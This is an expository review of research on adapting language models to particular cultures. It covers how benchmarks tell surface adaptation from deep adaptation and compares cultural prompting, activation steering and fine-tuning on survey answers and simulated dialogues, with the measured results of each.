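# Community-sourced data and fine-tuning for deeper cultural adaptation of language models

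## What shallow cultural adaptation is and how it is measured

Cultural adaptation means changing what a language model writes so that it fits the knowledge, norms and values of a particular culture or community. Schools already rely on it. India's National Council of Educational Research and Training has used AI to translate textbooks for the first two grades into 22 Indian languages, and a 2024 OECD survey found that 37% of teachers across member countries use generative AI for work. The results often look right at a glance because the names, foods and festivals have changed, but the adaptation is shallow if the reasoning, norms and values behind the text have not. Researchers have tried to make adaptation deeper by training models on cultural data, asking members of a culture to write or judge answers, letting the public draft the principles that guide training, and fetching local documents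 when a question comes in. To know whether these methods work, they need tests that can distinguish shallow adaptation from deeper adaptation.

A school mathematics problem shows the difference. In *Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?*, Suchdev and Lovato (2026) asked three models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to act as a primary school teacher and adapt 60 English word problems for pupils in India, Pakistan and Italy. One problem featured an Easter egg hunt, which became an "egg search competition on Eid" in the Urdu and Sindhi versions for Pakistan. Eid is a sensible holiday for Pakistan, but egg hunts are not part of it.

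### Surface and deep

Suchdev and Lovato take their distinction from a book on teaching by Hammond, who separates surface culture (food, dress, names) from deep culture (unspoken norms, ways of speaking, worldviews). To see which parts the models touched, they listed the people, foods, places, institutions and other things in each English problem and matched every one to its counterpart in the translation. That gave 6,489 pairs across seven languages. Each pair got one of five labels: preserved, localised, generalised, changed in type, or missing. For each kind of thing they then computed a balance,

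balance = P(localised) − P(preserved),

which runs from −1 (the models always kept it) to +1 (they always swapped it). Currency names came out at 0.94, personal names at 0.92 and foods at 0.79. Participant roles such as "student" stood at −0.98, and life events such as weddings and university admission at −0.90.

Their main example of a deep element that the models left unchanged is the school grade. The models kept "third-graders" everywhere, though Pakistani children are in "Class 3" and Indian children in "Standard 3". This example is only modestly deep, since a grade label is a fact about a school system and a longer list of substitutions would fix it. The annotation labels also record only what changed, not whether the change was apt, and neither annotator was proficient in Bengali, Italian or Sicilian.

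Some of the failures are visible only across many outputs. The prompt for Bengali named India as the country, yet the models gave prices in Bangladeshi taka in 77 of 101 cases, while the Hindi versions always used rupees. The outputs also became less varied. Suchdev and Lovato measured variety with Shannon entropy, which is higher when a set of values is more mixed, and it fell in all 21 combinations of language and model. Personal names lost 2.64 bits on average, roughly what happens when a pool of equally common names shrinks to a sixth of its size. Each problem can therefore look local even though a textbook of them would reuse the same few names. The three models date from mid-2025, and their newer successors may behave differently.

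*DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025) instead defines an adaptation as deep when the event and the scenario around it belong together. For example, a Bengali reader expects a story about the festival of Durga Puja to include "pandal hopping", or visits to the festival's temporary shrines. In one of the source problems, Billy sells DVDs to eight customers on a Tuesday. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, changed this to Rohan selling CDs to eight customers on Diwali. The name is Indian and the day is now a festival, but selling CDs has no connection with Diwali. In another problem, a contest over who can eat the most fruit roll-ups became a contest over parathas, a flatbread, which the contestants still had to "unroll" and which still measured "two parathas wide and 24 parathas long". Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar acknowledge that this part of the study relies on a handful of outputs from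 small models.

The larger part of the measurement is a count of how many of a model's replacements appear on a list of culturally specific items. Sahoo and colleagues compiled one such list, DIWALI, with 8,817 items specific to Indian culture from 36 states and union territories, and used it to score seven models. If a model replaces muffins, Christmas and beer with paratha, Diwali and ginseng, two of the three replacements match and the score is 2/3. The score depends heavily on the list used. Llama 2 7B scored 0.855 on exact matches against DIWALI, but 0.028 against an older list that other researchers had extracted automatically from web text.

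Models with high exact-match scores can also produce adaptations that Indian readers rate poorly. The score is meant to approximate readers' judgment, but it counts correct substitutions, which is a measure of surface adaptation. Llama 3.2 1B had the highest score of the seven models on the English-language version of the task, 0.933, yet five raters from different parts of India gave a sample of its adaptations 0.75 out of 5 for cultural relevance, the lowest rating of all.

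### What a model can get right, and where it can change

Neither study covers values. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024), a survey of 127 papers, defines knowledge, norms and values. Knowledge is information that people pick up through education or experience, such as the fact that tofu pudding is usually sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. Norms are the rules that govern how people behave. Values are beliefs about what is desirable, ranked by importance. A model might correctly state that a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate, but fail to identify when a guest in a story has broken that rule, and still express an American's view of how much religion matters. Each of the three needs its own test, because progress on one is weak evidence about the others.

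The remedies also act at different points. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when developers first train it on a vast body of raw text. Post-training covers all later instruction, preference and reasoning training. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Both stages change the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Cultural prompting and retrieval leave the weights unchanged. Cultural prompting names the culture in the instructions. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents when the question arrives and passes them to the model with it. The egg search at Eid could come from a lack of pretraining data on Pakistani holidays. It could also come from the prompt, which asked for a version that fitted the culture but didn't specify what to change.

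### The shared tests

To assess a model's values, researchers usually use the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey in which interviewers ask people, for example, how important God is in their lives on a scale from 1 to 10. Researchers put the same questions to a model and measure how far its answers are from a country's. Many use the survey's cultural map, devised by Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes its two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page notes that the two scales use only some of the survey's questions. The map shows each country as a single point, so it leaves out disagreements within the country. The survey's organisers also describe the shift towards secular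 and self-expression values as moral progress, an interpretation many respondents would reject.

Distance from a survey score can also make a model look better than it is. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that model answers for all countries clustered near the middle of nearly all six value scales. A country whose real score is near the middle will then look well represented even if the model has learned nothing about it. The study therefore combines the distance from the real score with how far the model's answers for that country depart from the global average.

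GlobalOpinionQA, the dataset that accompanied *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), covers more topics than the WVS by combining its questions with others from the Pew Research Center's international polls. A typical question is how important family is in one's life, with answers from "very important" to "not at all important". The dataset has the same main weakness as the WVS when used as a test: it measures how a model answers direct questions, which may differ from how it handles a user's actual request.

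*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can judge if behavior in a specific situation is socially acceptable. It contains 2,633 short scenes covering 75 countries. In one, Michael finishes everything on his plate at a dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal, which is not acceptable in Egypt, where leaving a little food signals abundance. The model must answer yes, no or neutral, given either the country alone, the country and a broad value (appreciation of the host's effort), or the exact rule. The best models of the time scored 51 to 56% with only the country and 59 to 63% with the value added. Given the exact rule, GPT-4 scored 87.6%, against 95.6% for people, so missing knowledge explains much of the failure but not all of it. Models did worst on neutral scenes, where no relevant norm is kept or broken. The best models averaged 42% on these even with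 a rule supplied, while people scored 98%.

The human scores on NormAd come from very few people. Two graduate students set the score for scenes given with the exact rule, and the human test that gave the country and value covered only India, China and South Korea, with 12 scenes for each. NormAd's scenes are all in English, and its norms come from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that describes each country's dominant customs. Rao and colleagues add that a fixed set of norms can entrench stereotypes as customs change.

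Two other tests mainly measure knowledge. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, collected everyday questions such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" and had people from 16 countries and regions answer them. The models they tested averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The scoring accepts any answer that an annotator gave, because members of a culture disagree about ordinary life. On a typical question, the most popular answer got only 3.16 votes out of 5. To make countries comparable, Myung and colleagues removed questions that could apply to only one country, which excluded much of what is distinctive about each place.

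Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, instead invited people to write questions from their own experience. The resulting 1,696 questions include "What do Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats?" (a packet of tissues). They kept a question only if at least four of five local checkers agreed on an answer, so the benchmark leaves out contested customs.

CulturalBench also shows how much the format of a test matters. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% when it picked one of four options, close to the human score of 92.4%. When Chiu and colleagues made it judge each option separately as true or false, with credit only for getting all four right, it scored 61.4%. Part of the drop comes from guessing, which earns 25% in the first format and 6.25% in the second. But a crude program that ignored the question and used the skill behind shallow adaptation, choosing the option with the closest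 statistical association with the country's name, got 40% of the multiple-choice items right. The models also averaged 21% on questions with several right answers, against 50% on questions with one, while people did about equally well on both.

### Model judges and national averages

Free text has no answer key and human raters cost money, so many researchers have another model score the adapted text using a description of the scale. Sahoo and colleagues did this with two small models and compared the scores with those of their Indian raters. The models gave all seven systems between 2.7 and 3.6 out of 5 for cultural relevance, while the human raters gave them between 0.75 and 2.68. One model gave 3.2 to Llama 3.2 1B, which the human raters thought nearly worthless, and scored the other systems about the same. Stronger models might do better, though a model with a shallow grasp of a culture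 seems a poor choice for spotting shallowness in others. The human raters' agreement with each other was also limited, ranging from 0.21 to 0.59 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Nearly all these tests treat a nation as a culture. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026) cites a review by Wu and colleagues of 105 cultural benchmarks, which found that they concentrate on majority populations, dominant languages and national categories. A good national score can hide poor coverage of regions and smaller communities. When Sahoo and colleagues traced the Indian foods that one Gemma model had chosen, most came from four large states and none from the north-east. Their own list, though finer than a national one, still groups the Bodo and Rabha communities under Assam. Language is no better than nationality as a proxy for culture.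 In Myung and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 scored about 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, though people in both speak Korean.

### How stable the answers are

A model's survey score is meaningful only if the model gives much the same answer when the question is asked slightly differently. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with five leading models of the time and 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options or asked for the option's text instead of its number, neither of which changes the question's meaning. The answers often moved by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reordering the options could therefore shift a model's answers further than a typical country differs from the average. This threshold is small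 because national averages remove the much larger differences between individuals, but it is the relevant one because studies using these surveys try to detect differences between countries.

Less direct questions fared no better. Khan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural tone, such as one individualist and one collectivist. Asking for reasons before the rating moved the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77, while changing the number of points on the scale never moved any preference by more than 0.09. Results on one set of values also did little to predict results on others. When the team grouped countries using only one or two of six standard cultural dimensions, the groups matched those from the full set barely better than chance. The same was true of the human data, so a short questionnaire is a poor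 guide to a culture, whether people or models answer it.

Khan and colleagues' clearest example is their test of a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by nationality. When GPT-4o had to choose between countries, Khan and colleagues also found a ranking. When they added a "no preference" option, GPT-4o chose it every time and the ranking disappeared.

Khan and colleagues allow that such surveys may give stable results in narrower settings. They recommend that researchers register their methods in advance and try to disprove their own results before publishing. The same caution applies to any claim that training has brought a model closer to a country's values. If researchers tested only one wording in one order, a small gain could be noise, or the model could have learned the questionnaire.

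## What prompting achieves without new data

Cultural prompting takes the least effort of any way to adapt a model, so a method that needs new data has to work better to be worth using. A typical prompt for a survey question starts with "You are a citizen of" and the country's name, then asks the question. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of advice about depression, gives a longer example that begins "you are an average human being born in China and living in China".

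A prompt like this can change which parts of its training a model draws on and correct a wrong assumption about where the user lives, but it can't supply a custom that is missing from the training data. The language of the prompt also matters. In the depression study, models rated the same case as more severe when it was described in English than when it was described in Chinese.

### Naming the country

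This line of work began with Tao and colleagues (2024), who asked OpenAI models ten questions from the WVS and its European counterpart, placed the answers on the Inglehart–Welzel map and measured the straight-line distance to each country. When the prompt named no country, the answers landed near Western countries. Naming a country moved the answers closer to that country in many cases. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with five models that anyone can download and found the same pattern. Naming the country cut the average distance by 29% to 56%, depending on the model.

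Results are less tidy on a different survey. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, on China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. They used a questionnaire by Geert Hofstede, who describes a national culture with six scores, such as individualism and power distance (roughly, how far people accept unequal power). Each score combines the average answers to four questions. For example,

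power distance = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C,

where m07 is the average answer to question 7 and C is a constant that centres the scale on 50. The distance between a model and a country is the sum of the six gaps:

distance = Σ |model's score − country's score|.

The large weights make this measure sensitive. If a model's average answer to one question shifts by one point on the five-point scale, the score changes by 25 to 40 points.

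When the prompt named the country, seven of the eight models moved closer to the six countries taken together. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance fell from 1,037 to 792, while Llama 3.1 moved further from five of the six countries. The eight models' total distance to Iran grew by 40 points, or about 3.5%. That averages five points per model, which a shift of a seventh of a point on one question could produce, so the Iranian result is better read as no improvement than as a real decline.

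Prompts for France increased the models' total distance to France by 13.6% and reduced their total distance to the United States by 11.5%. All eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. Most of the drop in distance to the United States came from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large, which had started further from it, while DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1 started near it and moved away. The word "France" seems to have produced a generic Western profile that resembles the American scores more than the French ones.

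### Searching for a better prompt

A person writing a prompt by hand may choose poor wording, so Eren and colleagues used DSPy, a program that searches for better instructions automatically. A second model proposes new versions of the instruction, and DSPy tries each one on a set of countries and keeps the version with the smallest average distance from the survey data. Eren and colleagues then tested the chosen instruction on countries the search had not used. The table gives average distances on the cultural map for their most successful set-up, in which GPT-OSS 120B proposed the instructions.

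| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt performed best on four of the five models, and on Llama 4 it cut the remaining distance by more than half. When a much smaller model proposed the instructions, the same search produced prompts that did worse than the hand-written one on three of the five models. The final test used new countries but the same ten questions, so the search may only have found a good way to answer this questionnaire.

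Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, used a soft prompt, a short series of number lists that the model receives in place of words. Their prompt had ten lists, and they kept the model's weights fixed. Hofstede's scores can be calculated only after the model has answered the whole questionnaire, which rules out the usual training methods, so they used a form of trial and error called differential evolution. It starts with several candidate prompts, mixes and alters them, and keeps those whose scores come closest to the target country's. One run took about 24 hours on average on a single high-end graphics processor.

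The trained prompts reduced the error on Hofstede's scores in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For Saudi Arabia on Llama 3.2 3B, the average gap fell from 37.1 points to 7.7. However, the search minimised this same error, and Masoud and colleagues could not hold back any questions for testing because every score needs all of its questions. On the WVS, a more independent test, a prompt containing a few hand-written cultural examples had a lower error than the trained prompt in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

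In a side experiment on China, the settings that gave the best Hofstede score also gave the lowest-rated answers. Masoud and colleagues had three OpenAI models compare the adapted answers with those of the unadapted model, on a scale where 50 means no preference and higher scores favor the adapted answers. Most settings scored between 65 and 80, but the one with the best Hofstede score got 10. A model can evidently match a country's survey profile while its ordinary answers get worse. The models in this study were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, and no people judged the answers.

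Prompts can have less effect on decisions than on survey answers. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people from 20 countries on dilemmas about whom a car should spare in a crash. A paragraph describing a country's values barely changed the models' choices. The team then used WVS data to write four personas for each country (a young, a middle-aged and an older person, plus a national average). They combined the model's preferences under all four and adjusted the result towards its earlier decisions for the same country. This reduced the mismatch with human choices by 10 to 24% on six of seven models and by 3% on the smallest, so most of the mismatch remained.

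### Local knowledge that appears only with a cue

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answers orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answers green, which is correct there. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured how common this is with questions that offered one American and one local answer. For Turkey, the gap is

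gap = P(local answer, given an English question plus "I live in Turkey") − P(local answer, given the question in Turkish with no country named).

Across seven models and four languages other than English, the gap was usually above 10 percentage points. It reached 68 points on questions in Bengali for Aya 8B, a model built to be multilingual. Larger models had smaller gaps, with 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B compared with 37 for the 8B version. Adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap. In these cases the model had already learned the local answer, and the problem was getting the model to use it (elicitation).

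Much of this evidence concerns surface markers. When the prompt named the country, Gemma 2 9B chose the local city 100% of the time, up from 43%, and the local personal name 91% of the time, up from 61%. On CulturalBench, whose questions cover everyday customs, naming the country raised the rate of local answers only from 75% to 86%. GPT-4o's gap also includes refusals. When the prompt didn't name a country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities, which is a reasonable response to a question about what is common "here".

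Naming the country also made the writing more uniform. Veselovsky and colleagues had five models write 30 versions of each of 24 short stories, and for every model the versions were more alike when the prompt named the country. A model used as a judge rated these stories as more stereotypical. Suchdev and Lovato's adapted mathematics problems also used a narrower range of names than the originals.

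Activation steering tries to get the local answer without the cue. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the activations for prompts that named a country, subtracted the average for the same prompts without it, and called the difference v. While the model wrote its answer, they added a multiple of v at one layer:

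new activations = old activations + αv,

where α sets the strength. On questions about names, this raised Gemma 2 9B's share of local answers from 61% to 74%, compared with 91% when the prompt named the country. On CulturalBench the improvement was at most three points out of a possible eleven.

A vector that Veselovsky and colleagues computed only from questions about names worked nearly as well on the other questions. This suggests that the model has a representation of "answer for this place" that isn't tied to one topic. Because every question had an American option, the vector could simply have meant "not American". That is less likely given that the improvement was similar when the options came from several cultures. The steered stories were almost as varied as those written without any cue, and the model judge found them less stereotypical than those written with the country named.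 The researchers acknowledge that people from the cultures concerned should check this.

Later attempts at steering have had mixed results. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) reports that vectors representing a language raised accuracy on cultural questions by at most 1.5 points for any locale, and that some set-ups lowered it. In *YaPO*, Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026) trained their vectors on pairs of better and worse answers. When the country was named, these vectors raised the average accuracy of Gemma 2 2B from 26% to 44% on questions for Brazil, Mozambique and Portugal. Accuracy for Morocco rose only from 12.6% to 14.0%, perhaps because a model this small contains little information about Morocco. The larger gains are weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than Veselovsky and colleagues' results, because Google's Gemini wrote the training answers and the vectors could have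 acquired new information from them.

Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, turned World Values Survey questions into practical choices. For example, instead of asking how important religion is, they asked whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They then steered three small models along the two axes of the cultural map, aiming at Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Some models were easy to steer and others were difficult. Steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other, and prompting had the same side effect.

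Dang and colleagues note that the two sets of values are correlated among people too, so the models may have learned a real pattern. The correlation still makes it hard to get models to match countries that combine traditional values with a strong emphasis on self-expression. Dang and colleagues' prompts did better than the one Dao-Sy and colleagues tried. A full profile of a country's survey answers brought the models' choices closer to that country than its name alone did, especially for India and Vietnam. The two studies used different models and different dilemmas, so it is unclear when a written description of values will affect decisions.

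### Frontier models on Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic

Most fine-tuning studies use models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which might already have the knowledge that fine-tuning is supposed to add. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, tested three leading models without additional training. Native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and dialect, then graded the answers. Each answer gained points for correct elements and lost points for errors, so scores could be negative.

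On the cultural questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 67% for Egypt and 17% for Iraq. Meta's Muse Spark scored 64% and −23%, and xAI's Grok 4.3 scored 19% and −9%. One question asked what Iraqis call their 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The answers are words for red and green, after the notes' colours. Muse Spark gave names for other sums of money, attributed them to inflation after 2003, and scored −70%.

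These scores probably understate what the models know. The writers revised or dropped any question that a model answered perfectly in a trial run, and only one person graded each answer. Long answers also lose more points to penalties. Muse Spark was the best of the three at finding the right dialect term, but it often lost those points by adding invented details. Abdoli and colleagues work for Perle AI, a company with its own network of experts for this kind of grading.

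The difference between Egypt and Iraq is also uncertain, because the Egyptian graders were more lenient and this could account for much of it. Invented facts, which leave a grader the least discretion, were only 1.7 times as frequent in the Iraqi answers as in the Egyptian ones, but customs or terms attributed to the wrong group, which a lenient grader might let pass, were about 117 times as frequent.

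Even so, better elicitation might not solve the banknote question. It was in Iraqi Arabic and about Iraqi money, so Muse Spark already had the kind of cue that closed the gap in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiments.

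## Fine-tuning on survey answers and synthetic dialogues

Fine-tuning could teach a model facts it lacks, such as what Iraqis call a banknote, but paying members of a culture to write thousands of training examples is expensive. Much of the early work therefore used answers that survey organisations had already collected and conversations that other language models wrote. This can cost as little as a few dollars per culture, but the improvement over cultural prompting has usually been small, and in several comparisons the trained models did worse.

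### Turning 50 survey questions into a training set

*CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that later studies tested and tried to improve. Li and colleagues chose 50 WVS questions on seven topics, including religion, migration and security, and gave each question one answer per culture. For example, the answer to whether men make better political leaders than women is "Strongly agree" in the Arabic training set and "Disagree" in the English one. They defined cultures by language and represented each by one or two countries. The Arabic answers are averages for Jordan and Iraq, and the Spanish answers for Mexico and Argentina.

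Fifty examples are very few for fine-tuning, so the team used GPT-4 to multiply them. GPT-4 first rephrased each question. A filter then turned the old and new sentences into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and discarded any paraphrase whose similarity to the original was too low (the cut-off was 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). In the next step, GPT-4 suggested synonyms for some of the words, and the filter checked the results again. With five paraphrases per question and two versions of each paraphrase, this gave

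50 × 5 × 2 = 500

new examples, all with the survey's original answers. Li and colleagues then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train one copy of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures, at about $6 each, and one further copy on all nine together.

The synonyms sometimes change a question's meaning. One of Li and colleagues' examples turns the wish to make one's parents proud into a hope to "bring vanity to my parents". Such errors seem uncommon, since 50 people with a strong background in English rated a sample of the new questions 4.6 out of 5 for similarity of meaning. Rewording a question also adds no information about the culture, which is a more serious limitation. Each model still learns only 50 answers, and when the team generated 1,000 new examples instead of 500, the scores fell.

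Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 datasets of texts that people had labelled as offensive, hateful, threatening, spam and so on. The nine separate models scored 8.1% higher on average than GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning, and the shared model scored more than 4% higher. There was no clear improvement for Korean. When the team used Llama 2 70B instead of GPT-3.5, the average gain was only 2.17%.

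A survey answer about political leaders has no obvious connection to whether a tweet is offensive, but Li and colleagues justify the link with psychology research on how well people's attitudes predict their behaviour. A simpler explanation for some of the gain is that GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without more context, while the trained models usually gave a definite answer. Giving definite answers can raise a model's score on a classification test even if the training has taught it nothing about the culture.

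### The same recipe on open models

Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, applied the same method to open-weight models and examined more closely what had improved. They covered the same nine cultures plus Greek.

For each culture they trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, and left the main model unchanged. Their method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works on the large tables of numbers, or matrices, inside a model. Changing a matrix W directly would mean learning a new value for every entry. LoRA instead learns two narrow matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

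adapted weights = W + s·BA,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. Adilazuarda and colleagues set the narrow side of B and A to 64, so for a matrix of this size the two would contain about 524,000 numbers between them, or 3% as many. This makes an adapter cheap to train and store, and a single copy of the main model can serve ten cultures by switching adapters.

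They tested the adapters on the same 68,607 labelled texts that Li and colleagues had used. The table gives average F1 scores. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model catches most of the offensive texts without flagging many harmless ones.

| Model | Prompt only | Survey-trained adapter for each culture |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 23.77 | 27.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 30.00 | 27.98 |
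| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 40.43 | 39.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 49.13 | 48.49 |

Only the base version of Llama did better with adapters than with a prompt. A base model has had pretraining but no post-training, so few people would use one as a chatbot. The three instruction-tuned models all did slightly worse with adapters. More than half of the instruction-tuned Llama's decline came from Spanish, where its score fell from 39.14 to 25.85.

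Part of the base model's gain probably came from giving fewer invalid replies rather than from learning about culture. An invalid reply might continue the tweet or repeat the question instead of choosing one of the options. After training on survey questions with short answers, the share of invalid replies fell from 20.12% to 14.68%, which can raise the score even if the model judges offensive language no better than before. On the instruction-tuned Llama, the share fell by about half, from 21.20% to 10.82%, yet the score went down, which suggests that the valid answers had become less accurate.

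Adilazuarda and colleagues also measured the training's effect on general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology. The average score fell from 35.05 to 33.57 for the base Llama and from 45.38 to 42.78 for the instruction-tuned one. Scores varied widely between adapters. The base model scored 48.67 with the Bengali adapter and 23.00 with the English one, even though both adapters were trained on the same survey questions and only the answers differed.

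Adilazuarda and colleagues suspected that survey answers were too far removed from behaviour. They cite a 1981 chapter by the psychologists Russell Fazio and Mark Zanna as evidence of a gap between what people think and what they do. Li and colleagues cite the same chapter to support the claim that people's behaviour is consistent with their opinions.

To bring the training closer to behaviour, the team added Wikipedia articles and scenes from NormAd, the benchmark of social situations. The instruction-tuned Llama reached an F1 score of 40.94 on the offensiveness task when trained on survey answers and NormAd scenes together, compared with 30.00 from a prompt alone. But across six mixtures of training data, Gemma's best score was 40.01 and Qwen's was 48.31, both lower than the models scored with a prompt alone.

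The format of the answers also explains some of the changes on MMLU. After fine-tuning on NormAd scenes alone, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 19.63, but 72.3% of its replies were invalid, apparently because it had stopped choosing from the options. With survey questions added back, it gave no invalid replies and scored 50.43, which is higher than before any fine-tuning. This gain is unlikely to reflect new knowledge of subjects like mathematics or biology, since the few hundred NormAd scenes are about etiquette.

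Some of these adapters match a culture only loosely, because their survey answers and Wikipedia articles cover different countries. The English adapter combined survey answers from the United States with an article on the culture of England. The Portuguese one combined answers from Brazil with an article on Portugal's culture, and the Spanish one combined answers from Argentina and Mexico with an article on Spain's.

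### Interference between cultures

Cultural interference means that training for one culture changes a model's behaviour for another or damages its general knowledge, as the losses on MMLU illustrate. To look for interference between cultures, Adilazuarda and colleagues tested every adapter on every culture's texts. If an adapter has captured something specific to its culture, it should beat the other nine on that culture's test. Their measure of this, C-DIST, is

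C-DIST = (1/n) Σ (Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ),

where n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the score of culture j's adapter on culture i's test. Suppose there are only two cultures, A and B. On A's test, A's adapter scores 40 and B's adapter scores 50, so A contributes 40/50 = 0.8. On B's test, B's adapter is the best, so B contributes 1. The average is 0.9.

With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned Llama had a C-DIST of 0.76. The Spanish adapter was the best on eight of the ten tests. On the Arabic texts, the Arabic adapter's score was only 42% of the Spanish adapter's. Adding the NormAd scenes raised C-DIST to 0.89, which Adilazuarda and colleagues take to mean that the adapters had become more distinct.

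C-DIST can also rise because the adapters have become more alike. If all ten were identical, each would tie for the best score on its own test and C-DIST would be 1. The detailed results suggest that something like this explains part of the increase. With survey data alone, the Chinese and Spanish adapters were the best on their own tests, but after the NormAd scenes were added, only the Spanish one was. Meanwhile, the average score of adapters on other cultures' tests rose from 72% to 80% of the best score on each test. The adapters' average advantage on their own cultures also grew, but only from about 4 percentage points to about 8.

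One proposed remedy for interference is to store each culture in its own adapter and add a router, which selects an adapter for each request. CultureManager, a 2026 system, does this and also tries to fix the failure of cultural training to carry over to new tasks. Routing can only work well if each adapter is good at its own culture, which wasn't true of adapters trained on survey answers alone. A perfect router would have sent the Arabic texts to the Arabic adapter, which scored less than half as much as the Spanish one.

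Separate adapters aren't always better than a shared one. When Adilazuarda and colleagues trained a single adapter on the survey answers of all ten cultures, the instruction-tuned Llama scored 34.57, compared with 27.98 for separate adapters and 30.00 for a prompt. Li and colleagues had found that with GPT-3.5 the shared model did worse than the separate ones. Adilazuarda and colleagues' shared adapter had far more training examples than the separate ones, so it may simply have become better at answering in the required format.

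### Simulated conversations

Survey answers describe attitudes in the abstract, but people usually learn a culture by watching and talking to others. Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to imitate this in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*. Their method, CLCA, trains a model on simulated conversations. They took the idea from research on how people acquire culture through imitation, instruction and understanding what others intend.

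First, GPT-4 adapts short social scenarios to each culture. For instance, a bar in London becomes a teahouse in Suzhou, and a character named Anthony becomes Henrik or Kenji. Llama 3.1 70B then plays both characters. In one scenario, a mentor and a student discuss a research project, and only the model playing the mentor is given her goal, which is for the project to reflect the university's priorities. The prompts also describe the culture using Hofstede's scores and the WVS cultural map. GPT-4 removes poor conversations, and a model labels the intention behind each line. In a Chinese conversation, for example, one label is that the speaker is being humble because this is expected towards someone of higher status or age.

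Smaller models then train on two tasks: producing each character's lines, and stating the intention behind a line and how it relates to social expectations. Changing a bar to a teahouse is shallow adaptation, so any deeper cultural content has to come from the dialogue. How deep the dialogue goes depends on how much the 70B model has already learned about how people talk to each other in each country.

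To test the result, Liu and colleagues had each model answer 44 WVS questions as 1,000 different people from each of five countries: China, Germany, Japan, Mexico and the United Kingdom. They took the demographic details of these people from real respondents. They then measured how far the model's answers were from the country's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₖ Pᵢ(k) log [Pᵢ(k) / Qᵢ(k)],

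where M is the number of questions, Pᵢ(k) is the share of the model's answers to question i that chose option k, and Qᵢ(k) is the share in the survey. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of answers have the same distribution.

Llama 3.1 8B improved the most. Its average divergence fell 15%, from 0.6011 to 0.5112, while a prompt that only named the culture left it at 0.6020. The share of simulated people whose individual answers matched those of the real respondent rose from 31.6% to 39.7%. Five of the other six models also improved, but Qwen 2.5 7B got slightly worse, from 0.4817 to 0.4880. Qwen 2.5 7B before fine-tuning was still closer to the surveys than any of the other models were after fine-tuning, so the choice of model mattered more than the method.

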